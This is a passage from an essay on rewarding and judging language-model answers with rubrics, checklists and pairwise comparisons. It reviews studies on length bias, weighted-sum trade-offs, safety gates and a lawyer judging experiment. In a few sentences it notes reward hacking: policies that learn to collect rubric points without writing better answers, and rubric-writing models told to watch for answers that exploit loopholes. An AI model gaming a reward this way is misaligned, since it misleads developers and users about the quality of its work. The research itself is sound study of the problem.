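Gunjal and colleagues found that either a rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and a rubric written from a reference answer added 12. Rubrics written by models did as well as those written by physicians, which should lower costs. The experiments showed that criteria beat a bare score out of ten, but every rating judged one answer at a time, so they didn't test criteria against relative comparisons.

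*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a test. The researchers had a large model write checklists for 130,000 real user requests and score pairs of answers against them. The model scored each answer 25 times per item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. They used a program to check things that language models count badly, such as how often a letter appears. They kept the 40 percent of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item, labeled the higher-scoring answer the winner, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs by DPO. They also repeated the training with winners picked by other methods, including Skywork, a leading reward model trained on comparisons.

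| Test | What the score means | Before training | Trained with checklists | Trained with Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follows every instruction | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 |
| FollowBench | Meets every constraint | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| InFoBench | Share of requirements met | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| Arena-Hard | Wins against GPT-4 | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | Wins against GPT-4 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

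In Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments, only checklists improved the model on all five tests. Checklists did better than Skywork on the three tests that count requirements, and Skywork did better on the two that count wins, so each method did best on the tests that resemble it. A developer who wants the model to follow detailed instructions has good reason to use checklists, but on this evidence, one who wants users to prefer its answers should hesitate. The same large judge without a checklist did worse than the checklists on every test, so the checklist itself helps, not just the stronger judge.

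Later studies found further gains from rubrics, but they used weaker baselines, and none tested rubrics against relative comparisons. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), training with rubric rewards improved three models' results on general tests, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. *Rubricon* (2026) reports better HealthBench scores from its refined rubrics than from another team's rubrics. Xie and colleagues used a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to train a policy, whose score on science rubrics rose from 0.23 to 0.64. In a blind check, people preferred its answers to the untrained model's for 72 of 100 prompts. A policy may also learn to collect points without writing better answers, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found in medicine.

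The results also weaken the analogy with the driving test. Learners can study a driving standard because everyone is held to the same one. Gunjal and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent, a fixed list of general criteria for all prompts. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what each question needed. Training well therefore takes tens of thousands of rubrics, and even if a developer publishes them all, people will read only a sample.

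### What a comparison leaves out

Xie and colleagues argue for collecting criterion judgments because rubric scores for two answers show which one won, whereas the result of a comparison doesn't show which criteria either answer met.

The burn rubric shows how much information a comparison loses. An answer can satisfy any combination of the rubric's three items, including none, so there are eight possible results for one answer and 64 for a pair. The weights give each of the eight results a different total, so the first answer wins in 28 of the 64 cases, the second wins in 28, and they tie in 8. Someone told only that the first answer won can't tell which of 28 cases occurred, while someone with the rubric labels knows the exact case and can see whether the model needs to learn about doctors or about butter.

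The argument is valid, but it covers only the qualities listed in the rubric. A person who reads both answers may disagree with the comparison derived from the rubric, as with the charming but wrong answer about the sky, and their choice then contains information that the rubric labels don't. So criterion judgments hold more information about the listed qualities than comparisons do, but may hold none about other qualities.

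In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often judgments made with a rubric match people's preferences. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known preferences, choosing hard cases, such as pairs in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Seven judge models then used a rubric to pick the better answer in each pair. When the judges wrote their own rubrics, they matched people's preferences for only 47 to 60 percent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50. With rubrics written by people, the same judges matched 73 to 85 percent. These figures are low partly because the pairs were chosen to be hard, but the gap between the two kinds of rubric was large for every judge.

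In one case a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". People preferred an answer that asked for the missing interest rate. The model's rubric had items for correct arithmetic but none for noticing that the question couldn't be answered, so the judge chose an answer that calculated the savings at an assumed 3 percent. A developer who had only the rubric labels would have had a detailed record of that choice but couldn't have told from it that the choice was wrong.

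A method that picks the preferred answer less often can still be more useful in training. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists picked the preferred answer less often than the reward model Skywork in every category that they report for both. On safety, the checklists picked it 71 percent of the time and Skywork 93 percent. Yet the model trained with the checklists followed instructions better than the one trained with Skywork. The researchers didn't design the checklists to teach safety, and relying on them for that would be risky.

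### Requirements that shouldn't be traded

Some requirements are minimums. The advice about butter is harmful in any tone, so a warm tone shouldn't make up for it, but in a weighted sum it can. If the burn rubric also gave 2 points each for a warm tone and neat formatting, an answer that recommends butter but does everything else well would get 12 points out of 16, or 0.75. The plain answer that recommends only cool water would get 9, or 0.56. Training that rewards these scores would favor the answer that recommends butter.

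Real rubrics allow the same trade. In the bicarbonate example, each essential item is worth 1 point out of 5.3 under the weights Gunjal and colleagues used for weighted sums. An answer that met every item except the one for the safe dose would therefore score 81 percent, even though the user asked for the dose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests how much such omissions affect a weighted-sum reward by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, which is within the noise, since rewording an answer moved it by about 1 point. Mentioning one more specific item, without any analysis of it, raised the reward by 7.3 points.

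A developer who wants to keep the weighted sum can give each minimum requirement more weight than all the ordinary items together. In the longer burn rubric, a weight of 13 on the butter item would be enough, since the other items add up to 12. But someone then has to change the weight every time the rubric grows.

Most designers instead set conditions that an answer must meet for its points to count. In *GAPS* (2025), a test of clinical answers, one critical safety error sets the whole score to zero. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, gives a penalty score to the whole category in which an agent breaks a strict rule. Yu and colleagues label each item essential or additional, and an answer gets no reward if it fails any essential item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups items by stage of care, and each group earns its points only if the answer satisfies every item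 in it. Good work therefore can't make up for a failure in the same stage, but it can still make up for one in another stage.

If all of the policy's attempts at a prompt fail a gate during training, they all score zero, and the policy gets no signal about which attempt came closest. A single wrong ruling by the judge can also reduce a good answer's score to zero. These are reasons to use few gates and word them carefully.

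A gate in the scoring formula also doesn't help if the judge has already let other strengths make up for a failed requirement. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that noted that one of two answers failed a requirement for complete replacement code, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. The risk is greatest when the judge gives a single rating based on the whole rubric, which was the best method in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. A developer may therefore want separate rulings on the few requirements that other strengths should never offset, and one overall rating for the rest.

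### Vague words, missing items and hidden norms

Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on assessment, supported grading against standards but doubted that words could define them precisely. In *Specifying and Promulgating Achievement Standards* (1987) he observed, much as Pollitt did later, that terms such as "adequate" or "clear" have no fixed meaning. Writing that counts as clear from a ten-year-old isn't clear enough from a lawyer. He proposed publishing examples of work at each level alongside the descriptions.

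AI developers can often answer Sadler's complaint by writing more specific criteria. "About 150 units over the first four hours" leaves little to interpretation, and a rubric for a single prompt can include that kind of detail. But some qualities are hard to specify this way. Xie and colleagues checked a judge model's rulings on 600 items by hand and found about 91 percent agreement after weighting. The disagreements were mostly about completeness, specificity and clarity, and seldom about facts or firm constraints. Sadler's complaint now applies mainly to these softer qualities, which may be most of what matters in an essay or a piece of advice.

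Sadler later raised a deeper objection in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), which describes teachers who find a piece of work brilliant as a whole but can't get its marks on the listed criteria to add up to a high grade. Adding the missing quality to the list helps only until another piece of work is good in a way the list doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding from AI research, that it is hard to approximate a complicated pattern of rewards with a fixed rubric.

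Supporters of criteria can answer that a rubric doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Zhang and colleagues gave one judge random selections of items from rubrics that people had written. The judge matched people's preferences 75 percent of the time with two items per prompt and 85 percent of the time with eight. But choosing the items is hard. Rubrics that models wrote for the same prompts recovered at best 54 percent of the items people had listed, and more than half of the models' items matched nothing in the human rubrics.

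Developers also add checklist items after something goes wrong. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed early on that their policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they added an item to every checklist for addressing the request directly, without padding and in a suitable tone. This fits Sadler's account, since the researchers learned what the list lacked only by looking at answers that satisfied it. The example also suggests that criteria work best for narrow tasks with known ways to fail. Sadler's objection still applies to creative writing, where an answer may be good in a way that nobody expected, and Zhang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no items may not capture quality there.

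In 1974, William Angoff, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, questioned whether criteria are ever independent of comparisons, remarking that there is a norm behind every criterion. Anyone who sets a swimming standard for eight-year-olds has some idea of how far eight-year-olds can swim. Similarly, someone who writes a rubric for an AI system has some idea of what such systems usually get right and wrong.

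Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write checklists either from the request alone or by looking at several answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. Training on the second kind of checklist produced a model that did better on two of three tests and tied on the third. Knowing how systems perform therefore seems to improve criteria.

Angoff's remark is right about where standards come from, but that origin doesn't make them norm-referenced in use. Once a rubric includes an item about cool running water, whether an answer meets it doesn't depend on what other systems write. Other answers affect the standard again only when somebody revises the rubric because too many are passing.

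## The case for combining comparisons and criteria

Angoff thought that writing a standard always involves a comparison, and Donald Laming, the psychologist whose work Pollitt drew on, thought that using one always does too. "All judgments are comparisons of one thing with another," he wrote in 2004. On this view, someone who rates a single answer is comparing it with something they remember, such as earlier answers or a mental picture of a good one. The psychologist Monica Biernat gives the example of calling her five-year-old brilliant. Nobody concludes that the child is ready for an Ivy League university, because listeners know which standard she has in mind.

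Researchers who combine comparisons and criteria think that comparisons help a judge notice how answers differ, while criteria help the judge decide which differences matter and when an answer is good enough.

### Comparing with a memory

If Laming is right, the usual distinction between relative and absolute labels needs rewording, because both involve comparison. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) proposes that in a comparison the judge sees the thing to compare with, while in a so-called absolute judgment they supply it from memory. This would explain why examiners can read the same grade description and still apply different standards, as Pollitt complained, and why a word limit is easier to judge consistently than clarity.

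People aren't necessarily good at comparing two answers. Laming described such judgments as "little better than ordinal". He thought that people without an objective basis for comparison can be swayed by the slightest suggestion, and he argued that exams should stick to questions that examiners can mark objectively. His argument supports narrow, checkable criteria more than it supports holistic comparison. Long texts are also hard to compare because nobody can take in two essays at once. The Cambridge researcher Tom Bramley suspected that judges who have to remember one script while reading another may rely on an internal standard instead of comparing the two directly.

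It also doesn't follow that anyone can do without a standard. British exam boards faced this problem when they checked whether a grade from one board was worth the same as that grade from another. Pollitt and Elliott, in *Monitoring and investigating comparability*, describe how examiners used to picture the work of a candidate right on a grade boundary, then judge whether each script was above, at or below it. Researchers couldn't measure how stable these mental standards were, and examiners with a very broad idea of "at the boundary" would find the boards comparable almost regardless of the scripts.

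The boards later switched to comparing pairs of scripts, which cancels out each judge's mental standard. But the resulting scale was hard to interpret, so researchers could add scripts whose original marks lay a known distance from the boundary. The comparisons ordered the scripts, and the added ones showed roughly where on the scale the boundary fell.

### Comparisons that reveal criteria

Sadler observed that people often discover what a list of criteria lacks only when they see work that the list doesn't fit. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, turned this into a training method called OnlineRubrics. Developers may also revise a rubric because most answers already pass it, but here the aim is to catch what the rubric has missed while the policy is still learning. For each prompt, training goes as follows:

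1. The researchers take eight answers from the current policy and eight from a control model, which is either the policy before training began or the policy from the previous step.
2. A second model reads the answers in pairs, one from each source, together with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights. Its instructions tell it to look out for answers that collect points through loopholes.
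3. The researchers have a model merge duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A grading model scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and the score serves as the reward. At the next step, the search for new criteria starts again.

The pairs serve only to bring out qualities that a judge might overlook in a single answer, and nobody records which answer is better.

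Rezaei and colleagues used two sets of prompts with human-written rubrics: 1,500 everyday requests, and 1,864 problems in science and mathematics. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters and compared OnlineRubrics with simpler ways of extending a rubric. One was to add the same general criteria to every prompt. Another was to extract new criteria from one answer at a time. The results for everyday requests were:

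| Training reward | Score on new prompts' human rubrics | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubrics and general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human rubrics and criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
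| OnlineRubrics, compared with the starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers did clearly better than criteria drawn from single answers at winning comparisons, but the two did about equally well on the human rubrics. So the pairs seem to have revealed qualities that the rubric writers hadn't listed. However, AI models judged the comparisons, so these may be qualities that AI models like. GPQA-Diamond avoids that doubt because its questions have correct answers. On that test, OnlineRubrics raised accuracy from 36.2 percent with human rubrics to about 38 percent, while criteria from single answers lowered it to 33.6 percent. The test has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to three or four more correct answers.

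Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to add criteria. They prove that the error in a training step has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so each missing criterion the method finds lowers that limit. The proof doesn't cover cases where an added criterion is wrong.

One of their examples shows how that could happen. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn these points. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues present as a strength that the rubric omits. The other adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid, which they consider accurate but unnecessary. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded the claim of specificity would reward an error.

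Other researchers extract criteria from pairs in which people have already chosen a winner. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, had a large model analyze each answer's strengths and faults, quoting the relevant passages, and then write a short rubric to explain the choice. They threw out any rubric that led a judge to pick the rejected answer. They then used 3,000 examples to train a smaller model to write such rubrics. With its rubrics, a judge with no special training picked the preferred answer 85.8 percent of the time on average across three tests, compared with 76.4 percent without a rubric. The figure was 79.0 percent when the rubric writer had learned from examples that skipped the analysis, so analyzing how the answers differed accounted for most of the gain.

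### Comparing one criterion at a time

Criteria can also structure a comparison. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenRS, in which a judge model first lists the differences between two answers. Following fixed guidelines, the model then writes weighted criteria for that pair and scores the comparison on each criterion from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). An ordinary program computes the weighted average of the scores.

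Suppose the judge compares the two answers about the sky and picks three criteria: the right cause (weight 5), easy words (3) and vividness (2). A is much better on the cause, slightly worse on the words and much worse on vividness:

score for A = (5 × 2 − 3 × 1 − 2 × 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.3

A wins narrowly. B gets credit for its mirror, even though the rubric written in advance had no item for it, and a developer can see exactly how much credit it got.

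The 0.3 still doesn't show whether A is good. Jia and colleagues therefore add pass-or-fail checks on each answer alone, for requirements such as a word limit. Each check raises or lowers the answer's score by a fixed amount. To save time during training, they pick one of the policy's answers to a prompt at random and compare the others with it. If all the answers improve equally, the comparison scores stay the same, and only the checks can reflect the improvement.

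Jia and colleagues tested which parts of OpenRS mattered. On four tests of agreement with known preferences, OpenRS averaged 89.4 percent, against 86.1 percent for a version that scored each answer separately. On RewardBench 2, one of the four, accuracy fell from 90.7 to 86.2 percent when the judge had to write the criteria before seeing the answers, and to 85.4 percent when the judge used an earlier draft of the guidelines. The wording of the guidelines therefore mattered at least as much as comparing answers in pairs.

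They also used OpenRS as a training reward. The resulting model averaged 71.3 on five tests, compared with 69.4 for a model trained with separate scoring and 68.4 for one trained with a conventional reward model. But nearly three quarters of the gain over the reward model came from JudgeMark, a test of how well a model judges writing. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the model trained with OpenRS did slightly worse.

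*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to predict which of two programs people will prefer. For each criterion, a judge model picks a winner, declares a tie or reports that it lacks the evidence to decide. If it declares a tie, a model tries to split the criterion into finer ones. The judge then repeats each comparison with the programs in reverse order, and the method drops any criterion on which the verdict changes. A final judge weighs the remaining verdicts without a formula, because one serious bug can matter more than several small advantages in style. This is another way to handle requirements that shouldn't be traded off against others, such as the one about butter on a burn, though it relies on the judge to recognize them.

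The method raised a judge's accuracy at picking the better of two programs, or calling a tie, from 60.4 to 66.3 percent. Some of the gain came from notes that a model wrote, using a fifth of the data, on what people care about and the judge tends to miss. Earlier methods that scored each program separately against criteria did worse than the same judge with no criteria. So criteria can make a judge worse at predicting preferences if the judge never sees the two answers together.

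### Comparisons that train a judge of single answers

A tester who has only one answer can't use a judge that needs two. Scores for single answers are expensive to collect from people, but large sets of comparisons already exist. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used comparisons to train a judge model that scores one answer at a time.

The judge scores an answer using a few general criteria and some that it adds to suit the prompt. It does this several times for each answer in a pair. Suppose people preferred A to B, and the judge scores A at 9, 7 and 5, and B at 6, 4 and 5. Training rewards the judge for each of A's scores that is above B's average of 5, so it rewards the 9 and the 7 but not the 5. The reward for the 9 is larger because 9 is more than two points above that average. In the same way, training rewards the judge for all three of B's scores because they are below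 A's average of 7. Over many pairs, the judge learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers that people prefer.

Jian and colleagues also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the same comparisons. With 8 billion parameters, the reward model did better on RewardBench, scoring 86.3 percent to PaTaRM's 84.3. PaTaRM did better on RM-Bench, another collection of answer pairs, scoring 78.7 percent to the reward model's 70.3. They then had each model pick the best of eight answers written by a small model. PaTaRM's picks beat those of a reference system 20 percent of the time, and the reward model's picks did so 15 percent of the time. When a stronger model wrote the answers, the two did equally well.

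PaTaRM's judge learns only the gaps between scores from the comparisons, even though the scores look absolute. If the judge added two points to every score, every reward in the example would stay the same. The comparisons therefore don't determine what a 7 means. That has to come from the wording of the criteria and from how the model used the scale before this training.

### A zero point for harm

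An older project, *Safe RLHF* (2023), found a way to set the zero point on the harm scale. Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people which of two answers was less harmful, and also whether each answer was safe or unsafe. People compared helpfulness separately. When both answers are dangerous, the comparison shows which is milder and the safety labels show that neither is acceptable.

The researchers trained one model on both kinds of harm label. The comparisons set the distances between harm scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The safety labels act as comparisons with an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, whose score is always 0. If an answer's harm score is c, then:

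P(unsafe) = eᶜ / (eᶜ + 1)

An answer with a score of 2 has an 88 percent chance of being unsafe, and an answer with a score of −2 has a 12 percent chance. In Laming's view, even the safety label is a comparison, but this helps the developer because the point of comparison stays fixed.

Dai and colleagues trained a model to be more helpful while keeping its average harm score below a limit. Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53 percent to about 2 percent. A limit on the average still allows a few harmful answers if the rest are safe enough.

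Later methods that Rezaei and colleagues review also keep separate rewards for separate goals, and some adjust the balance between them during training. OpenRS also mixes comparisons with pass-or-fail checks, but it adds the two together in training, so a big win in the comparison can make up for a failed check unless the check carries enough weight. Asking people how much they would pay for an answer is another way to get a meaningful zero.

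### A taste for length

Combining comparisons and criteria can also make judges' tastes look like standards. If judges tend to pick longer answers, a model that explains their choices may write criteria such as "gives specific details".

Some of the criteria from OnlineRubrics raise this suspicion. One prompt in the science set asks for an economical way to make a chemical. The method added 13 criteria, including ones for yields and temperatures, monitoring, purification, costs and larger-scale production. Only one called for a concise answer.

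The length-adjusted column in the table estimates how often a model would win if its answers were no longer than its rival's. OnlineRubrics gained about 8 points over human rubrics before the adjustment and about 3 after it, so by this estimate length accounts for more than half of the gain. But human rubrics alone raised the win rate from 30.0 to 46.4 percent, and the adjustment removed that gain completely. So when people write criteria as lists of things to include, they also encourage longer answers, just as criteria drawn from comparisons do.

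In the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more impressive style. The 8-billion-parameter model that Jian and colleagues started from got 62.8 percent of these right. Training it on comparisons alone, as a Bradley-Terry reward model, lowered its accuracy to 56.2 percent. PaTaRM, which learned from the same comparisons but also uses criteria, got 74.7 percent. The criteria may not account for the whole difference, since PaTaRM also writes out its reasoning before it gives a score and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't.

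Liu and colleagues report that a judge using their rubrics without further training scored 81.1 percent on the same hard pairs. In one of their examples, a user asked for an executive summary of a company's website. Without a rubric, the judge preferred a long, heavily formatted answer that broke off mid-sentence. With a rubric that required a complete summary, it chose a short answer instead. But a rubric can also overcorrect. This one prohibited headings and bullet points that the user hadn't asked for, which would count against a good summary that used them.

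OpenRS also did well on RM-Bench, scoring 92.4 percent overall, against 82.6 percent for a conventional reward model of the same size and family. Li and colleagues check for consistency by reversing the order of the programs. This exposes a judge that favors whichever program comes first, but not one that favors longer programs, which will pick the same program both times.

### Bad criteria and borrowed preferences

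Criteria can introduce errors into a comparison. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, took 300 hard pairs from RM-Bench and had a model write several rubrics for each. Their judge picked the right answer 61.0 percent of the time without a rubric and 74.7 percent with a good one, but only 49.3 percent with a poor one. Some of the gap between good and poor rubrics is built in, because GPT-5 had classified them partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the other.

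Their remedy is to let the judge reject a rubric. They measured how far each rubric moved a judge toward or away from the answer people preferred, and used the most helpful and most misleading rubrics as training examples. One model learned to write helpful rubrics. The judge learned to spot misleading ones and decide without them. Its average accuracy on four tests was 78.5 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for a judge that hadn't learned to do this and always used the rubrics. They also trained policies on the new judge's choices. One policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 25 percent, compared with 19 percent when it was trained on the choices of a judge without rubrics. Its unadjusted win rate rose slightly less, so longer answers don't explain the improvement.

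Kawabata and Sugawara's method still counts a rubric as helpful when it leads to the answer that people preferred. If length or polish swayed those people, the labels will be biased too. Jia and colleagues make this objection to any rubrics derived from preference pairs, and they don't show OpenRS which answer people chose when it writes criteria for a pair. But they tuned its general guidelines to agree with about 2,000 human choices, so people's tastes can still influence it. They also concede that a judge model may form its own preference as soon as it sees both answers.

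*Rubrics on Trial* describes a more direct test of a single criterion. A model writes good answers that violate the criterion, then edits them to satisfy it. The criterion passes if the edits make the answers better. One that demands needless detail should fail, because the edited answers would be longer but no more useful. The test works only if whoever compares the two versions doesn't also prefer needless detail.

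## Which judgments are more accurate, and what they cost

To find out which kind of judgment is more accurate, researchers need a right answer that came from neither method, because a method checked against its own judgments would look more accurate than it is. Legal memos and school essays have no definitive ranking, so researchers use substitutes. Some deliberately vary the quality of the work and check whether judges can recover the order. Others check whether an essay's score predicts how the same student does in another exam. In the main study of the first kind, comparisons were clearly more accurate than rubrics and took less time. In a recent study of the second kind, quick marking against written levels gave more accuracy per hour than comparing did.

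### The same legal work, judged both ways

Yang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench many times each. The tasks included analyzing a motion to dismiss and drafting a closing checklist. In each prompt, they set one target level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", for six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each of the three levels and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs, which also takes three judgments.

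| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in which the intended better answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the judgments reproduced the intended order, and random guessing would average 0. In the third row, random guessing would give 50 percent, and equal rubric scores count as half a win.

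Yang and colleagues value the time of most of these lawyers at $125 an hour, so the median comparison costs $4 and the median rubric score about $10. For lawyers at large firms, whose time they value at $1,000 an hour, the costs are $32 and $79. These figures don't include the work of the experts who wrote and reviewed the rubrics.

### Why the two measures give such different gaps

Measured by rank correlation, comparisons are almost perfect and rubrics almost useless. Measured by win rate, comparisons lead by about 13 percentage points. Both measures describe the same lawyers, but rank correlation describes them as a group, while win rate looks at one judgment at a time.

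Yang and colleagues pooled everyone's judgments of a task before calculating the rank correlation. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons and averaged the rubric scores. Each pair of levels in a task received about 17 comparisons. Pooling turns a modest advantage in individual accuracy into a large one. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each has a 66.9 percent chance of being right, their majority will be right about 93 percent of the time. If each has a 54.2 percent chance, the majority will be right about 64 percent of the time.

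The actual results are close to this calculation. The pooled comparisons ranked good above intermediate in 93 percent of the tasks, excellent above good in 83 percent, and excellent above intermediate in 97 percent. The averaged rubric scores did so in 60, 53 and 57 percent, respectively. The correlation also magnifies small errors because there are only three levels to rank. Swapping two neighboring levels lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5.

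The pooled figure is more relevant to a tester who can afford many judges for a few systems, while the win rate is more relevant to someone who buys one label per pair. By the win rate, about a third of the comparisons were wrong.

Adding more lawyers wouldn't necessarily have made the rubric scores more accurate. Pooling cancels mistakes that differ from one judge to the next, but everyone who uses a rubric shares its omissions. With enough scores, the average settles on the order the rubric implies, even if that order is wrong. Comparisons have the same weakness if judges share a bias.

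### How much of the advantage was length

In 99.3 percent of the pairs, the answer that was meant to be better was also longer. An excellent answer was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. Length could have helped the lawyers, but they didn't simply pick the longer answer, or they would have been right 99.3 percent of the time instead of 66.9 percent.

To find out, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs. The excellent answers stayed the same, but the model rewrote each weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. The excellent answers' share of wins fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

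A simple model separates the effects. Let L be the number of percentage points that being longer adds, and Q the number that everything else about the excellent answer adds:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66 percent of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance.

The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 57 percent for the share of the advantage not associated with length. It relies on the assumptions that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered. It also doesn't separate bias from good reasons for preferring a longer answer. For example, a lawyer may rightly prefer a longer legal answer because it covers more exceptions.

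The model implies that if the two answers were equally long, the excellent one would win 57 percent of comparisons, only slightly more than the rubrics' 54 percent. This makes the study much weaker evidence for comparison itself than the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 suggests. It doesn't prove that the methods are equal, because the two percentages come from different sets of pairs and longer answers may also earn more rubric points.

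The lawyers' speed also suggests that they relied on quick impressions. A good reader gets through about 300 words a minute on screen, according to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*. At that rate, a lawyer could read about 580 words in the median comparison time. In half the pairs, one answer was roughly 600 or more words longer than the other, so a lawyer who took the median time couldn't have properly read even the extra part of the longer answer. Taking longer seems to have helped a little, since the better answer won 71 percent of the slower comparisons and 65 percent of the quicker ones.

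### Rubric items that didn't tell answers apart

Yang and colleagues also compared the rubric scores item by item. On about three quarters of the items that award points, answers at two different quality levels earned the same number of points. Even excellent answers earned more than intermediate ones on only 14.1 percent of items, and they earned less on 10.5 percent.

The items were on topic. For five of the rubrics, Harvey explained the purpose of every item, and 80 percent of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those concerned completeness. Two memos that mention the same clause can both earn the point for it, even if one explains the consequences far better. A rubric with items about the explanation might have separated them. The result therefore counts against these rubrics more than against criteria in general.

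Which answer is really better is also open to question, because "excellent" here means that a prompt told a model to be excellent. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the resulting differences realistic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the levels this close so that comparing wouldn't be too easy. But GPT-5.4 checked the levels by comparing answers, so its result confirms only that a judge who compares can see a difference.

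Lawyers with seven or fewer years of experience chose the intended answer in about 74 percent of comparisons, while those with 20 or more years did so in only 56 percent. The senior group had just seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, either long practice makes lawyers worse judges or the prompt's definition of excellence differs from theirs. The second explanation seems more likely to me, in which case some of the "errors" were sound judgments.

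### AI judges on the same answers

Yang and colleagues gave the same work to eight AI models, and all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing. Four of them show how widely the results varied:

| Judge | Intended better answer won, by comparison | Intended better answer won, by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
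| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

With rubrics, these four models did worse than chance. GPT-5.4 did so largely because of the penalties. On average, it gave excellent answers 10.3 points and intermediate ones 9.4, but it deducted 3.0 points from excellent answers and 1.9 from intermediate ones, leaving totals of 7.3 and 7.5. Longer answers may contain more to find fault with. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores were higher for excellent answers than for intermediate ones in 83 percent of tasks, instead of 37 percent. The lawyers' results hardly changed when Yang and colleagues removed the deductions.

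Claude Opus 4.8's score of 89 percent doesn't establish that it judges legal work better than lawyers do, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored 99.3 percent. The experiment that reversed the lengths used human judges, so it doesn't show whether Opus relied on length. GPT-5.4-mini also scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4, although surface features such as word count and the number of headings predicted the smaller model's choices much better than the larger model's.

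The original prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, but real work is often strong in some ways and weak in others. A further test therefore gave GPT-5.4 1,500 pairs with mixed strengths. It picked the intended answer 58 percent of the time by comparing and 45 percent with rubrics, so its advantage from comparing didn't depend on the qualities rising or falling together.

### Quick marking against written levels

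The small number of answers in the legal study suited comparisons. Three answers make three pairs, so both methods needed the same number of judgments. With hundreds of answers, comparing takes many more judgments than marking.

Walland and Benton measured how this affects the cost of marking English essays from the GCSE, an exam that students in England usually take at 16. They tried comparisons, ranking in packs of ten, and a new method called levels-only marking, in which an examiner reads one essay and picks a level from 0 to 6 for content and organization and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. The examiner uses written descriptions of the levels but skips the slow part of ordinary marking, which is choosing an exact mark within each level. These are judgments against criteria, though the criteria are much broader than the items in a legal rubric.

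Walland and Benton tested each method on a different set of 150 essays. They measured accuracy by how well the scores correlated with the same students' marks for a similar essay in another GCSE English paper, which they call predictive value. Reliability is how consistent the scores are. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
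|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | 0.50–0.73 (earlier research) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
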